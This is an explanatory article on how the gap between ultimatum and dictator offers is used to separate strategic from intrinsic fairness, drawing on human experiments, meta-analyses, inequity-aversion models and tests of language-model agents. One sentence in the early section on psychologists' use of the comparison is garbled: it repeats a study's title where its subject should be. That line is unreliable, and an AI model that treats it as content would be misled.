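# The gap between dictator and ultimatum offers as a measure of strategic fairness in AI agents

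## The two games and the gap between their offers

Economists use the ultimatum game and the dictator game to study how people share money. In both, one player divides a sum with a stranger. In the ultimatum game the stranger can refuse the division, and then neither player gets anything. In the dictator game the stranger has no say. People tend to offer more in the ultimatum game, and experimenters interpret the difference between the two offers as the part of fair-looking behaviour caused by fear of refusal. Researchers now test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on both games, partly because people may come to let such systems bargain and divide money for them.

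### Rules and self-interested predictions

We call the sum the stake and set it at 100 units, which the players can split only into whole units. We call the player who divides it the proposer in both games, though papers on the dictator game often use "dictator".

In the dictator game, the proposer picks a number x from 0 to 100. The recipient gets x, the proposer keeps 100 − x, and the game ends. In the ultimatum game, the proposer also picks x, but as an offer to a responder, who sees it and accepts or rejects it. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game if the responder accepts, and zero for both players otherwise. The responder's power to reduce both payoffs to zero is called the rejection threat, and it is the only difference between the two games.

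In an ultimatum game, a refusal has to take away the proposer's money as well as the responder's. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, had crowdworkers and a language model write everyday stories with the structure of the two games. They found it extremely difficult to get a convincing reason why the proposer's money should vanish after a refusal, so they let the proposer keep it. A responder in that version can still refuse out of injured pride, but the proposer loses nothing, so offers made under that rule would belong with dictator offers.

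A proposer who cares only about money gives 0 in the dictator game. The ultimatum game has two decisions, and game theorists solve it by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. A responder who also cares only about money accepts any positive offer x and is indifferent at x = 0, since either choice leaves them with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 99, or offers 0 if sure that an indifferent responder would accept. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which has models play both games with a stake of 100 play tokens, gives the same benchmarks of offering 1 in the ultimatum game and 0 in the dictator game.

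The ultimatum prediction requires backward induction as well as selfish players. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that the game has a great many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the responder plans to reject everything below 40 and the proposer offers 40. A lower offer would earn the proposer zero, a higher one would give money away, and the responder cannot do better than accept 40. The same argument works for any other number, so every division of the stake is an equilibrium outcome. Backward induction rules out all but the equilibria with the lowest offers, because it requires the responder's plan to make sense at every offer, including offers that are never made. A responder who wants only money would accept 30 rather than get nothing.

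Human responders reject small offers often enough that making them reduces a proposer's expected earnings. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, put the most profitable offer, given how real responders behave, at around 40 to 45 per cent of the stake. A near-equal offer in the ultimatum game therefore doesn't reveal the proposer's motive. A proposer who offers 45 per cent may think a near-equal split is right, or may not care about the responder but have a good idea of which offers get rejected. According to Cooper and Kagel, early ultimatum experiments left this question open, and Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, took it up by running the ultimatum game alongside the dictator game.

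### The offer gap and the strategic share

The comparison yields two figures. The offer gap is the average ultimatum offer minus the average dictator offer, each as a share of the stake:

offer gap = (ultimatum offer − dictator offer) ÷ stake

The strategic share divides the same difference by the ultimatum offer:

strategic share = (ultimatum offer − dictator offer) ÷ ultimatum offer

If a group of proposers offers an average of 45 out of 100 in the ultimatum game and 25 in the dictator game, the offer gap is (45 − 25) ÷ 100, or 20 percentage points. The strategic share is 20 ÷ 45, or about 44 per cent.

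The 25 units that the proposer still gives when the other player cannot respond are usually read as intrinsic fairness. The other 20 are read as strategic fairness, given to avoid the expected loss from rejection. On this reading, intrinsic fairness accounts for a little over half of the ultimatum offer.

Psychologists and neuroscientists read the comparison in much the same way. *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?* uses it to assess *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?*

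*Trait Reward Sensitivity Modulates Connectivity with the Temporoparietal Junction and Anterior Insula*, a study of brain connectivity with 54 participants, treats higher ultimatum offers as a sign that people are acting to maximise their earnings. The comparison does not support this, because a proposer who gives away 25 units for nothing in return in the dictator game is not maximising earnings, however much more they offer in the ultimatum game.

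The two figures can come apart, as a few invented pairs of offers show:

| Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 50 | −10 | −25% |

The pair 1 and 0 is what a textbook selfish proposer would offer when expecting a selfish responder. Its offer gap is almost the same as that of a proposer who gives half in both games, though the two behave very differently. The strategic share separates them, but it is unstable when the ultimatum offer is tiny and undefined when that offer is zero. Readers therefore need both offers to interpret a gap near zero. The bottom row, where the proposer gives more without the threat of rejection, cannot be split into intrinsic and strategic giving, because the strategic part would be negative.

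The subtraction also assumes that the proposer's concern for the other player is equally strong in both games. Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018) question this assumption in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*. They describe an account on which people share by intuition and hold back only after they reflect and see that selfishness is safe. Selfishness is plainly safe in the dictator game, so reflective people suppress their generosity there. On this account, part of the gap comes from a preference for sharing that people suppress in the dictator game, and calling the whole gap strategic overstates the role of calculation about the responder.

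### How a language model plays

A language model plays these games by replying to a written prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internals anyone can download. Their dictator prompt tells the model that it is a decision maker with a partner, gives it 100 dollars to divide, and requires it to reply with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. Their ultimatum prompt keeps the same stake and reply format but makes the model a proposer. It adds that the other player will accept or reject the offer and that both receive 0 after a rejection.

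A language model can make different offers in response to the same prompt, so one reply is not enough to measure its typical offer. The model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model may offer 50 in one run and 40 in the next. Experimenters usually run the prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier answers, and average the offers.

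Zhang and colleagues calculated offers directly from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and computed the weighted mean. If a model assigned a probability of 70 per cent to 50, 20 per cent to 40 and 10 per cent to 30, its offer would count as 35 + 8 + 3 = 46, even though it would never offer 46.

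An average over a thousand human participants covers people with different habits and views, whereas a thousand such draws all come from one system given one prompt. Taking more draws gives a more precise estimate of how that system answers that prompt, but no information about how it would answer a slightly different one.

Nobody pays the model, either. The stake exists only in the prompt, and there is usually no responder, so the model loses nothing if its offer is rejected. Payment matters with people. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate the results of both games when they paid the players, but could not replicate those of the ultimatum game when they did not. A model can only play unpaid, so its offer gap measures its response to the description of a threat.

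### What "offer" and "preference" mean for a model

A model's offer is the number, or the spread of numbers, that it produces when a prompt sets out the rules of a game. The measure does not require the further claim that a model that offers 50 wants to be fair. The word "preference" can also be used without that claim. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, explains that economists use the word for the choices people make, and in particular for the trade-offs they make between things they value. Even if a model values nothing, it can still have a pattern of choices about how to divide money.

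Whether such a pattern deserves the name depends on how stable it is when the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues found that their model gave 46.4 per cent of the stake on average under the neutral dictator prompt. Inserting the word "selfish" before "decision maker" lowered the average to 22.1 per cent, while inserting "generous" instead raised it to 49.1 per cent. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often show a strong preference for fairness in the dictator game, and that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, significantly affects what they do.

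People also respond to instructions, and Cooper and Kagel note that modest changes in procedure change human results in these games. But if one adjective can halve the amount a model gives, a figure for its intrinsic fairness applies only to the model with that prompt. "Intrinsic" then means only that the model still gives when the prompt contains no rejection rule, whether or not it cares about the recipient.

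### Why the distinction matters for AI agents

An AI agent here is a model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating a price or dividing a budget. Chan and colleagues expect language models to take part in a growing share of consequential interactions, including some with no human on either side, and argue for testing how models handle conflicts of interest before deployment. Many of these interactions resemble one of the two games. A supplier who dislikes a purchasing agent's terms can walk away, like the responder in the ultimatum game. A customer whose refund is left to an agent's discretion may have to accept whatever it gives, like the recipient in the dictator game.

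An agent whose fairness is entirely strategic would treat the supplier well and the customer badly. Tests in which the other side always holds a veto would not reveal this, because such an agent passes them as long as it expects unfair offers to be rejected. The test should therefore include the dictator game, which removes the veto.

People may also judge a machine's offers by a different standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 2,658 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States took part in two experiments, rating how socially appropriate various moves were when made by a person or by a language model acting on a person's behalf. They rated dictator offers from a model as less appropriate than the same offers from a human, and found it more appropriate to reject a model's ultimatum offer. If people act on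 these ratings, an AI proposer is more likely than a human to have its offer rejected. An agent that responds to this risk has more reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but not in the dictator game.

A large gap is therefore a warning about how an agent may treat those who cannot refuse. A small gap is harder to interpret. When both offers are near half, the agent may have a settled preference for fairness, or it may simply not respond to the threat of rejection. A model that writes 50 whenever a prompt asks it to divide 100 dollars would make the same two offers as a fair agent, but they would not show how it would behave if the sums or the wording changed.

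## What the gap looks like in human experiments

Forsythe and colleagues tested the fairness hypothesis in 1994. If proposers share only because they think sharing is right, offers in the ultimatum and dictator games should be the same.

### The 1994 experiment

The experiment varied the game (ultimatum or dictator) and the payment (players either received the money they divided or did not). *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the dictator half of the design. With a stake of $5, the researchers ran paid and unpaid sessions in April and again in September, which let them check whether the results would repeat. They then ran one paid version with $10. Each person played a single game with an anonymous partner. Everyone, including players in the unpaid sessions, received a fee for turning up.

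Proposers sat in one room and recipients in another. Participants read in their instructions that the money had been "provisionally allocated" to each pair and that the person in room A could propose how much each would get. According to *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, a master's thesis that reviews the research (Lehtinen, 2024), the proposers worked in groups of eight and could notice one another. Later experiments usually stop dictators from observing each other's choices.

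*Bargaining by Children* (Harbaugh, Krause and Liday, 2003) reports that, with payment, ultimatum proposers offered an average of 46 per cent of the stake and dictators gave 22 per cent. The offer gap is 24 percentage points, and the strategic share is 24 ÷ 46, or about 52 per cent. On the usual reading, fear of rejection accounts for about half of what these proposers offered.

The average hides large differences between dictators. Bolton and colleagues report that in the $10 game, 79 per cent gave something, 20 per cent gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Cooper and Kagel instead report that the most common offer drops from half in the ultimatum game to zero in the dictator game, with a cluster of equal splits remaining. The two descriptions may refer to different stakes. Under either description, few dictators may have given close to 22 per cent.

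A comparison of averages can miss such differences. A group in which everyone gives 25 has the same average as one in which half the people give 50 and the rest give nothing. Forsythe and colleagues therefore used the Epps-Singleton test, which compares entire distributions and allows for offers in whole units. Harbaugh and colleagues explain that the usual alternatives are more likely to overlook a real difference between two sets of ultimatum offers, because they either assume a continuous scale or compare only the middle of the two distributions.

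When players played for money, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain the offers. This conclusion is about the group as a whole. Some dictators who gave half might well have offered half in the ultimatum game too, and fairness alone may explain their offers. The experiment can't identify them because each person played only one game.

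The ultimatum proposers had good reason to fear rejection. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) cites a $10 ultimatum experiment by Roth and colleagues in which American responders rejected offers of 30 per cent or less at least half the time. A proposer who tries to keep $7 and has an even chance of acceptance earns $3.50 on average, less than the $5 from an accepted equal split.

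Doubling the stake from $5 to $10 did not change the results, but $10 is a small sum. Cooper and Kagel report that when Slonim and Roth raised the stake in Slovakia to three months' wages, the average ultimatum offer fell only from 45 to 43 per cent. Dictators may be more sensitive to the stake. Lehtinen cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues, which found that larger stakes slightly reduce giving in the dictator game but not in the ultimatum game. He also describes an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues in Bangladeshi villages, where dictators gave 25 per cent of a day's wages but only 3.7 per cent of about five months' income. When the experimenters assigned the money to the recipient at the start and let the dictator take from it, recipients kept around 30 per cent at both stakes. If ultimatum offers hold steady while dictator gifts shrink, the gap should widen as the stake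 grows, though this seems to depend on who is assigned the money at the start.

### Playing without payment

Language models always play without payment, and removing payment affected the two games differently in people. Unpaid dictators behaved much the same in April and September, but their gifts were distributed differently from those of paid dictators. Only the unpaid ultimatum results failed to replicate. An offer gap calculated from unpaid players would therefore be unreliable mainly because of the ultimatum offer, which is supposed to reflect the response to the threat of rejection.

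A large 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games by Christoph Engel is more reassuring about unpaid play. According to Lehtinen's summary, it found no significant difference in average giving between hypothetical and real play. This need not contradict the 1994 result, because two groups can have the same average gift but different distributions of gifts.

Harbaugh and colleagues have direct evidence that responders misjudge what they would do with real money. They ran both games with schoolchildren for tokens that could be exchanged for goods or cash, then asked each child for the smallest offer they would accept. Judging by these answers, 51 per cent would reject an offer of three tokens out of ten, but only 23 per cent of the children who actually received such an offer rejected it. Boys accounted for most of the exaggeration. Refusing an unfair offer is easy when the responder gives up nothing,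 and a proposer in an unpaid game has to guess how a responder would behave when neither of them has anything to lose. This may partly explain why the unpaid ultimatum results were unstable.

There is no firm human baseline for the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers when players are unpaid. Most of the standard human figures come from paid players, while the model is unpaid. Having people play the same unpaid game as the model would be a closer match, but the ultimatum offers in that comparison would be unstable.

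### Pooled averages

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40 per cent of the stake on average and responders reject 16 per cent of offers. Engel's meta-analysis, the usual reference for the dictator game, covers 129 papers and 616 treatments. Lehtinen reports that dictators in it gave 28.35 per cent on average. About 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing, about 17 per cent gave half, and just over 5 per cent gave everything.

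Subtracting one average from the other gives a gap of about 12 points, half the size of the 1994 gap. However, the two collections contain different kinds of experiment. Engel included dictator games with variations that change giving considerably. For example, dictators give more when the recipient is a charity and less when they have earned the money themselves.

*Social preferences across different populations* avoids some of this by applying the same selection rules to both games. It includes only experiments with two anonymous players, at least $4 of real money and at least eight possible divisions, and leaves out those in which participants had earned their role or had already played another game. The remaining 96 ultimatum results average 41.5 per cent, and the 144 dictator results average 25.3 per cent. A regression that allows for publication bias (the tendency of some results to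 get published more readily than others) raises these averages to 42.6 and 30.6 per cent.

| Source of the averages | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, paid players | 46% | 22% | 24 | 52% |
| Oosterbeek and colleagues and Engel | 40% | 28% | 12 | 29% |
| *Social preferences across different populations*, simple averages | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16 | 39% |
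| The same, allowing for publication bias | 42.6% | 30.6% | 12 | 28% |

People offer roughly 12 to 24 points more when the other player can refuse, which is a wide range for a benchmark. A language model with a gap of 13 points would look typical compared with the pooled figures, but unusually insensitive to the risk of rejection compared with the 1994 experiment.

Most of the disagreement comes from the dictator game, where the averages in the table span almost 9 points, compared with 6 for the ultimatum game. Dictators are known to respond to details of procedure. Bolton and colleagues describe experiments by Hoffman and colleagues with the same $10 stake. In one version, dictators sealed their gifts in envelopes so that even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, and two thirds gave nothing. Gifts were also lower when participants won the dictator's role in a quiz. Hoffman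 and colleagues took the envelope result as evidence that people give partly because someone is watching.

Later evidence for this effect is weak. *Social preferences across different populations* finds no significant difference between dictator games with and without the extra anonymity. Bolton and colleagues also found no effect when they tested for it directly, and they suggest that differences in the written instructions explain much of the variation between studies. That explanation is a bigger problem for the offer gap than anonymity would be, because a change of wording could change the estimate of intrinsic fairness without any change in the people.

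### Differences between countries

*Social preferences across different populations* mainly tests whether the gap depends on a country's economic development. It estimates what proposers would offer at each end of an index that combines income per person, poverty and the Human Development Index. At the top of the index, the ultimatum offer is 38.3 per cent and the dictator offer 20.6 per cent, a gap of nearly 18 points. At the bottom, the offers are 42.5 and 36.5 per cent, a gap of 6 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

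Ultimatum offers barely change between the two ends of the index. The gap is small in the poorest countries because dictators there give much more, so in these data a gap near zero goes with generosity towards people who cannot refuse. The size of the difference is uncertain, because these are predictions for the extremes of the sample and the estimated range for the ultimatum offer at the bottom of the index runs from 38 to 47 per cent. The data are compatible with either no gap or a moderate one in the poorest countries.

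Location also complicates comparisons between countries, because researchers tend to use laboratories in rich countries and field sites in poor ones. With development held constant, dictators gave about 6 points less in laboratories than in the field, while ultimatum proposers offered about 3 points more. Moving the two games into a laboratory would therefore widen the gap by about 9 points, which is most of the difference in gap size between the richest and poorest countries. Even after adjusting for location, dictators gave less in more developed countries.

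A small gap could also arise where responders rarely reject low offers. Harbaugh and colleagues cite Joseph Henrich's work with the Machiguenga, a people in the Peruvian Amazon, who offered 26 per cent on average in the ultimatum game and almost always accepted even lower offers. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered 48 per cent. An entirely selfish proposer among the Machiguenga could come close to the textbook offers of 1 in the ultimatum game and 0 in the dictator game, with a gap near zero.

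### Why different samples make a weaker comparison

All the figures so far compare one group of people with another, and the groups can differ in ways unrelated to the rejection threat. This is less of a problem in the 1994 experiment, where both groups took part in the same study, than in pooled averages. In *Social preferences across different populations*, half of the ultimatum results date from before 2002 and half of the dictator results from 2008 or later, and the average stake is about $41 in the ultimatum games and $19 in the dictator games. Regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have recorded.

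Group averages also cannot show how many people respond to the threat of rejection. Suppose the average offer is 46 in the ultimatum game and 22 in the dictator game. Everyone might offer 24 points less once the threat disappears. Or half of them might drop from 46 to nothing while the other half drop only from 46 to 44. The gap is 24 points either way, but in the second case half the people are almost entirely strategic and the others hardly at all. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to observe the same people in both games.

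### Children who played both games

Harbaugh and colleagues had 310 children in two small Oregon towns play both the dictator and ultimatum games. The children were in second, fourth, fifth, ninth and twelfth grade, with average ages from seven to eighteen. Each child played both roles in both games, with a different anonymous classmate each time, and had ten tokens to divide as proposer. Younger children spent their tokens on toys and school supplies, and older ones exchanged them for cash.

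| Grade (average age) | Children | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (7) | 74 | 35% | 3.5% | 31.5 | 90% |
| Fourth and fifth (9–10) | 106 | 41% | 14% | 27 | 66% |
| Ninth (14) | 90 | 45% | 12% | 33 | 73% |
| Twelfth (18) | 40 | 43% | 21% | 22 | 51% |

Overall, 78 per cent of the children offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, 7 per cent offered less, and 15 per cent offered the same in both. Among second graders, 92 per cent offered more in the ultimatum game. The most common pair of offers was five tokens in the ultimatum game and none in the dictator game, except among twelfth graders, many of whom offered close to an even split in both.

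Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that children can play strategically by the age of seven, and that the main change as they grow up is in their preference for fairness. The table fits this conclusion fairly well. Dictator offers rise with age from almost nothing to a fifth of the stake, and the strategic share falls from 90 to 51 per cent, close to the figure for the paid adults of 1994. The offer gap has no steady trend with age.

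Calling the youngest children strategic needs some qualification, however. Harbaugh and colleagues used how often classmates rejected each offer size to estimate which offer would have earned the most in each grade. The best offer for second graders was two tokens, and they offered 3.5 on average. For twelfth graders it was four, and they offered 4.3. The second graders clearly noticed that the other child could refuse, but they offered far more than they needed to. They may have overestimated the danger of rejection, disliked the risk or wanted to be nicer in the ultimatum game. Their best offer is uncertain because the estimate rests on only eight rejections.

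Differences between girls and boys also came from the dictator game. In the two oldest grades, girls gave 2.1 tokens as dictators and boys gave about one, while their ultimatum offers were similar. The boys had a larger gap because they gave less when there was no threat of rejection, so the larger gap isn't evidence that they understood the threat better.

### Each person's gap as a score

The Oregon data show several problems with measuring a person's strategic fairness by subtracting their dictator offer from their ultimatum offer. On this measure, a child who offers five tokens in the ultimatum game and none in the dictator game would score 50 points, and a child who offers five in both would score zero.

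The order of the games matters. In their first decisions, twelfth graders gave about as much in the dictator game as others in their grade offered in the ultimatum game, although only about ten students made each of these choices. When twelfth graders played the ultimatum game first, they later gave as little in the dictator game as second graders did. How earlier partners had treated a child made almost no difference, so the drop seems to come from having played the ultimatum game at all. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues in which American students showed the same pattern and Honduran students did not. Having the same people play both games removes the differences between samples but lets the first game affect the second.

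Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators who play repeatedly decide how much to give based on the money available in the whole session, not in each game. A person who has already been generous may feel entitled to keep more the next time, but measuring fairness by the offer gap assumes that each decision is independent.

It is also unclear what the score measures. If some people are more fair-minded than others in both games, generous dictators should tend to make generous ultimatum offers. Harbaugh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a child's two offers. When they allowed the relationship to vary with age, generous dictators made smaller ultimatum offers among the younger children and larger ones among the older children. These patterns explained so little of the variation that the researchers thought it most reasonable to conclude that the two behaviours had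 very little connection at any age.

Fairness may still play a part in ultimatum offers, but when nearly everyone offers four or five tokens because of the threat, there is little variation left for generosity to explain. Twelfth graders' ultimatum offers were very similar, while their dictator offers varied widely. If offers in the two games are uncorrelated, about three quarters of the variance in twelfth graders' scores therefore comes from the dictator game. Among second graders, about three quarters comes from the ultimatum game. A high score thus mostly identifies twelfth graders who give little when the recipient is powerless, and second graders who offer a lot when the responder can refuse. Some of the variation among the older students also comes only from which game they played first.

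Finally, each child's score is the difference between only two offers, one from each game, so an experimenter cannot tell whether it reflects a stable trait or an impulsive choice or misunderstanding in either game. Averaging over many children reduces this noise in the group result but not in each child's score. With language models, researchers can reduce the noise and avoid the order effect by repeating each game in fresh conversations.

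## What the gap measures when a proposer has both motives

A proposer may both care about the other player and fear rejection. To see what the offer gap then measures, we can combine the two motives in one calculation and work out the resulting offer in each game.

### One calculation for both games

Let U(x) be the value a proposer places on giving the other player x and keeping 100 − x. Economists call this value utility, and it can include concern for the other player. For a purely selfish proposer, U(x) is the money kept, 100 − x. The other player can't reject a dictator's gift, so a dictator chooses the x with the highest U(x).

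An ultimatum proposer also has to consider that the responder may refuse. The acceptance curve, p(x), is the proposer's estimate of the probability that the responder will accept an offer of x. We set the value of a rejection to 0, so an offer of x has an expected value of p(x) × U(x), and the proposer chooses the x that maximizes this.

The dictator game is the same problem with p(x) equal to 1 for every offer. A proposer who doesn't consider the responder's decision also behaves as if p(x) were 1, so they make the same offer in both games.

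If larger offers are never less likely to be accepted, the calculated gap cannot be negative. Any offer below the one a proposer prefers as a dictator has a lower U and no better chance of acceptance, so the proposer has no reason to make it in the ultimatum game. If a proposer gives 50 as a dictator but offers 40 when the responder can reject, something outside the calculation must explain the difference. The proposer may value the outcomes differently in the two games, for example, or make mistakes.

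### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

Economists often use a utility function from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players it is:

U = own money − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far you are ahead)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The parameter α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Later papers often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. After a rejection both players have nothing, so neither is ahead and the outcome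 is worth 0, as the calculation requires.

A proposer who gives up to half of the stake is never behind, so only β matters:

U(x) = 100 − x − β × (100 − 2x)

Giving one more unit costs the proposer 1 but shrinks their lead by 2, which is worth 2β to them. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if β is above 0.5, and this holds for every unit until the split is equal. So a dictator with a β below 0.5 gives nothing, and one with a β above 0.5 gives exactly half. Giving more than half would cost money and put the dictator behind.

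### Five proposers

Suppose the proposer believes that an offer of x will be accepted with probability p(x) = min(1, x/40). The chance of acceptance then rises linearly from zero to 50% at an offer of 20 and 100% at 40, and stays at 100% for higher offers.

A selfish proposer with this belief expects to earn 40 from an offer of 20 (half of 80), 52.5 from an offer of 30, 60 from an offer of 40 and 50 from an offer of 50. The best offer is therefore 40, at the lower end of the 40 to 45 per cent that Cooper and Kagel say is most profitable with real responders. The same person gives nothing as a dictator.

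With a β of 0.4, the proposer's utility as dictator is 60 from giving nothing and 50 from giving half, so they also give nothing. In the ultimatum game, an offer of 40 is worth 52 and an offer of 50 is worth 50, so they offer 40 too. With a β of 0.6, giving nothing as dictator is worth 40 and giving half is worth 50, so the proposer gives half. They also offer 50 in the ultimatum game. An offer of 40 would be just as safe, but they dislike being ahead.

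Two more proposers complete the comparison. One offers half of any sum by habit, without considering payoffs. The other is selfish and believes that responders accept any positive offer.

| Proposer | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Dislikes being ahead a little (β = 0.4) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Dislikes being ahead a lot (β = 0.6) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
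| Offers half by habit | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Selfish, expects any positive offer to be accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two proposers with different preferences have the same gap of 40. The one with a β of 0.4 cares about the other player, but not enough to give when each unit given adds only one unit to the other player's payoff. If the experimenter doubled every unit given, giving 1 unit would shrink the lead by 3. That reduction is worth 1.2 to this proposer, more than the unit given up, so they would start giving, while the selfish proposer would still give nothing.

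A selfish proposer, a proposer with a β of 0.6, and a proposer who halves by habit all have a gap of 0 or 1, for unrelated reasons. The dictator offer identifies the selfish one, but separating the other two requires changing the payoffs or the responder's veto.

### Beliefs about the responder

We made up the acceptance curve in these examples, but Fehr and Schmidt derive one from the responders' own preferences. A responder who accepts less than half ends up behind the proposer, while rejecting leaves both with nothing. Responders accept if the money outweighs their dislike of being behind, measured by α, which happens when the offer is at least 100 × α/(1 + 2α). A responder with an α of 0 accepts any offer, while one with an α of 0.5 rejects offers below 25, one with an α of 1 rejects those below 33, and one with an α of 4 rejects those below 44. The threshold is below 50 for any α, so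 every responder accepts an equal split.

To match the results of ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. An offer of 25 is accepted by 60 per cent of responders and earns the proposer 45 on average. An offer of 33 is accepted by 90 per cent and earns about 60, and an offer of 44 is accepted by everyone but earns only 56. A selfish proposer who knows these proportions therefore offers a third. A proposer whose β is above 0.235 prefers to offer 44, because their dislike of being ahead makes the extra money worth less to them. Above 0.5 they offer half.

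The same proposers would give 0, 0 and 50 as dictators, so their gaps are 33, 44 and 0. The proposer with a moderate dislike of being ahead has the largest gap, 44, while the entirely selfish one has a gap of 33. Ranking people by their gaps would not rank them by selfishness, even if they all had the same beliefs.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 per cent of proposers have a β of 0, 30 per cent a β of 0.25 and 40 per cent a β of 0.6. The average predicted offer is then 43 per cent in the ultimatum game and 20 per cent in the dictator game, a gap of 23 points. Paid players in the 1994 experiment offered 46 and 22 per cent, a gap of 24 points. The averages match well, but the model predicts that 60 per cent of dictators give nothing and 40 per cent give half, whereas most of the 1994 dictators gave something in between.

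A selfish proposer can produce almost any gap, depending only on what they believe about the responder. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives an example with a 40-cent stake. The proposer always gives nothing as a dictator. In the ultimatum game, they offer nothing if they believe the responder has an α of 0, 10 cents for an α of 0.5, 16 cents for 2 and 17.78 cents for 4. The gap therefore ranges from 0 to 44 per cent of the stake.

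### Proposers who give less than half

The Fehr-Schmidt utility cannot produce a dictator who gives a quarter, because each unit given is worth the same as the one before. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction, and suggest making the dislike of a lead grow faster than the lead itself. The first units given then bring the most relief, and the dictator stops somewhere between nothing and half. For example:

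U(x) = (100 − x) − 0.02 × (50 − x)²

The second term is the penalty for falling short of an equal split. It is 50 when the dictator gives nothing, 12.5 when they give 25 and zero when they give half. Giving nothing and giving half are both worth 50 to this dictator. Giving 25 is worth 62.5, the most of any gift, because at that point giving slightly more would reduce the penalty by no more than it reduced the dictator's own payoff.

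With the acceptance curve that reaches certainty at 40, the same person offers 40 in the ultimatum game. They would rather give less, but the risk of rejection outweighs the saving. The gap is 15 points and the strategic share is 37.5 per cent.

Now suppose this person becomes slightly more pessimistic and believes that only offers of 50 or more are certain to be accepted, so that p(x) = min(1, x/50). An offer of 40 now has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and is worth 46.4. An offer of 45 is worth about 49, and an offer of 50 is worth 50, so they offer half. The dictator offer is still 25, which makes the gap 25 points and the strategic share 50 per cent. An experimenter who compared this person with their more optimistic self would conclude that they had become more strategic, even though their preferences have not changed and they calculate just as carefully as before.

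Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, found giving that no version of this utility can explain. They gave both players $10 and let one send money to the other, tripling every dollar sent. Because the players start out equal, any gift leaves the giver behind, so a person who dislikes unequal payoffs should keep everything. Still, 19 of the 30 dictators gave something. Cox and Sadiraj propose a utility that rises with both players' money and gives the other player's money at least as much weight when the proposer is ahead as when they are behind. In the ordinary games, where the stake is fixed and each dollar given up reaches the other player as one dollar, this altruistic proposer can also give anything from nothing to half, and would be hard to distinguish from the person with the squared penalty. Both utilities leave the same problem in interpreting the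 gap, because the problem comes from multiplying U by p.

### The ceiling at half

A proposer in the Fehr-Schmidt model never offers more than half, because an equal split is certain to be accepted. A person's gap can therefore be no larger than 50 minus their dictator offer. Someone who gives 45 as a dictator can add at most 5 points, however much they fear rejection.

Real responders give proposers even less reason to offer more than half. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, ran both games over the internet with members of a representative Dutch panel and asked responders how they would react to each possible offer. More than 90 per cent accepted offers close to an equal split, but only just over 55 per cent would accept the whole stake. About 43 per cent of responders rejected both very small and very large offers. Many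 proposers expected this, although they had had no chance to learn it.

The ceiling also affects comparisons between groups. With the dictator offers in *Social preferences across different populations*, a ceiling at half limits the gap to 13.5 points in the poorest countries and 29.4 in the richest. The estimated gaps of 6 and 18 points are about 44 and 60 per cent of those maximums. The richest countries still have the larger gap on this measure, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw gaps.

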